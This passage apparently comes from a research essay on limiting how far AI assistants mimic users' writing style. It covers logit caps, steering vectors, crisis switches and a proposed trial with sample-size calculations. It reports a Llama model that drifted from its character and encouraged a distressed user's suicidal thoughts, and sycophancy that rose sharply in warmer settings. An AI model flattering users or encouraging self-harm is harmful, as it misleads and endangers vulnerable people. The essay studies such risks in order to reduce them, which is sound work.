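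The method cannot be reversed simply by subtracting its adjustment. If a reply used slightly fewer pronouns than the user's message, subtraction would push it toward using even fewer, which would widen the gap and strengthen the next push until the reply soon had hardly any pronouns. Similarly, a reply that started slightly above the user's rate would fill up with pronouns.

A developer who wanted a consistent style could instead set the assistant's usual rates as the targets, in place of the user's. Durandard and colleagues designed the method to allow fixed targets. But stories need more pronouns than instructions do, so each kind of task would need its own targets.

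For a cap, the software would intervene only when the reply went too far toward the user:

ceiling = assistant's usual rate + k × (user's rate − assistant's usual rate)

Here k is the share of the difference between the assistant's usual style and the user's that the assistant may close. If emoji normally make up 0.2 percent of the assistant's writing and 4 percent of the user's, and k is 0.25, the ceiling is 1.15 percent. The software would lower the logits of emoji only when their share exceeded that ceiling.

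This could work for emoji and a list of slang words, but it would not work well for the layers that the proposal holds back, because a word list can't show whether "signal" refers to a delusion or a phone.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Emotional tone is easier to change inside the model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that controlled how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They could add any amount of it while the model was writing. On most standard tests, the versions they used with participants scored within 2 to 5 percent of the unmodified model.

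In simulated conversations, users asked the model to change its manner partway through. Models whose manner was set by a prompt changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models hardly changed. This resistance to change is useful in an experiment but would be a drawback in an assistant that is meant to let users lift the limit.

Over four weeks, participants rated the colder versions about as helpful as the warmer ones, but scored them 5 points lower out of 100 for likeability and 7 points lower for engagement.

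Steering can also set a limit that changes a model's internal activity only when the model goes past it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models' internal activity moved from its usual pattern when the models played other characters, then kept that measure within its normal range. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. Nobody has shown that copying a user's style moves a model in the same direction, so a developer would need to find a separate direction for matching.

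### A switch for crises

A crisis switch would let the assistant match the user's style freely until software detected signs of crisis, such as talk of suicide, and then move it to a plain, steady voice. Most users would lose nothing, but the software would miss some people in crisis and flag many others who are fine.

The change of voice could also do harm. Someone who has joked with an assistant for weeks and then writes "i dont want to be here anymore" might feel that the assistant is pulling away if it suddenly switches to measured prose. Brandt and Wang found that people liked a shifting style less than a fixed one even in everyday chat. Developers could make the change smaller by limiting emotional intensity from the start and having the assistant keep the user's ordinary words after the switch. The assistant should stay in the plain voice for the rest of the conversation, even after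 a cheerful message.

A switch could also respond to the model's behaviour instead of the user's apparent mental state. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, a distressed user confided in a Llama model, which drifted from its usual character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Their measure detected the drift, and the cap reduced it.

### Why a steady voice is different from divergence

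A trial of these limits needs to treat maintenance, where the assistant keeps its own style, separately from divergence, where it moves away from the user's. Suppose a user writes "hey can i freeze cheese". An assistant that maintains its style might say, "Yes, but it may turn crumbly, so grate it first." One that diverges might say, "Cheese may be frozen, although its texture is liable to deteriorate." If another user asks the same question in formal English, the first assistant gives the same reply, but the second has to become casual and might say, "yep, just grate it first".

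People shift their style away from someone else's to show that they belong to a different group, so a user may read such a shift as rejection. Formal replies to a casual user are likely to seem cold, and slang in reply to a formal letter may seem disrespectful. An assistant that keeps the same style with everyone doesn't shift away from the user, though it will still feel distant to people who write very differently.

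The most important comparison is between an assistant that matches the user's writing and one that keeps a steady voice, because a steady voice is what developers would most likely choose in place of matching. If researchers compared the matching assistant only with one that diverges from the user's style, they couldn't tell whether matching had made people less careful or the diverging assistant's coldness had made them more careful.

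### The missing trial

Each participant in the trial would use an assistant with one style throughout (matched, steady or diverging) and receive both correct and incorrect advice from it, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment on warmth.

Participants would have to write first so that the assistant had a style to match. They could describe what they need in a few messages, and a language model would then rewrite a prepared answer in the assigned style. The rewrite should keep the same facts, length, confidence and reading difficulty, and add no praise. Researchers would also need to measure similarity to the user in the finished conversations, as in an audit, because Brandt and Wang's two versions turned out to be about equally similar to the user.

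The tasks need answers that people can check. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on assistants that ask clarifying questions, each flawed reply violated a single constraint of the task. In a trial of matching, a participant might need a phone contract for under £15 a month with no credit check, and the assistant might recommend one that costs £14 but requires a credit check. Preparing such errors in advance is safer than waiting for the model to make them. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly.

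The trial should measure four outcomes:

- **Acceptance of wrong advice.** The main result would be whether each person accepts the first wrong recommendation, since anyone who catches one mistake will probably be warier afterwards.
- **Checking.** The study's website could include a search tool and the full contract terms, and record what people open. It should count other AI tools separately from ordinary websites, because in Yazan and colleagues' experiment only the AI tools went with more accurate answers.
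- **Task success.** This is whether the person ends up with a suitable contract, whatever the assistant said.
- **Return use.** Over the following four weeks, participants could choose between the assistant and a plain search page for new tasks.

Researchers who measure how often people return to an assistant should also ask whether they liked it and found it useful, because people may come back without enjoying it more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, yet grew sadder about each week's conversations ending. Testing only a single session could also make a plain voice look less popular than it would be in the long run. In the trial, the warmer versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

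A trust questionnaire could be a secondary measure. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which encouraging people to deliberate made them rely less on bad advice, even though they rated the experience worse.

### How many people it would take

Suppose people accept wrong advice 50 percent of the time from the matched assistant and 40 percent of the time from the steady one. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

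n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.40:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 people per group, or 1,170 for three styles. If one in ten dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 1,300. A trial of that size is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people using each of five versions for a month.

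Smaller effects take many more people to detect. A fall from 50 to 45 percent would require almost 1,600 per group. Testing all three pairs of styles with a strict correction would raise the original figure to about 515, so the study would need fewer people if it named matched versus steady as the main comparison in advance.

Giving each person several wrong answers would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because some people accept nearly everything. With three wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.35 between one person's responses, the trial would need about 220 people per group, compared with 130 if the responses were independent. It would also have to allow for people becoming more suspicious as they went along.

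### What the results would mean

The case for limiting style matching would be much stronger if people accepted clearly more wrong advice from an assistant that matched their style than from one that kept a steady style, but no more correct advice. That would mean matching made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

If matching a user's writing style made people equally more likely to accept good and bad recommendations, whether to limit it would depend on how often the assistant is right and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and matching makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would accept 95 more good ones and five more bad ones. That would probably do more good than harm for recipes, but it might not for medicines, where the harm from one bad recommendation can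 outweigh the benefit of 19 good ones.

The case for matching without a limit would be stronger if matched users completed more tasks successfully and accepted no more wrong advice. A statistically non-significant difference in how often users accepted wrong advice would not be enough to show that matching has no effect on it. With 390 people per group, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so a measured difference of zero would make a ten-point effect unlikely but leave a five-point effect possible.

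If only the diverging assistant made people more careful, keeping a steady voice would not make users check answers more closely. Developers would have to decide whether the extra care was worth making users feel snubbed. They could probably find a kinder way to encourage checking.

The trial could only partly test the view that developers should limit agreement instead of style, because the researchers would fix the advice in advance. To test it fully, they would also need to let the assistant write its own answers in each style and count how often it endorsed users' false beliefs. Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent between their coldest and warmest settings, so changing an assistant's manner can also greatly change how often it agrees with users. If matching users' style changed neither the assistant's judgments nor how readily people accepted wrong advice,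 a limit on agreement would be enough.
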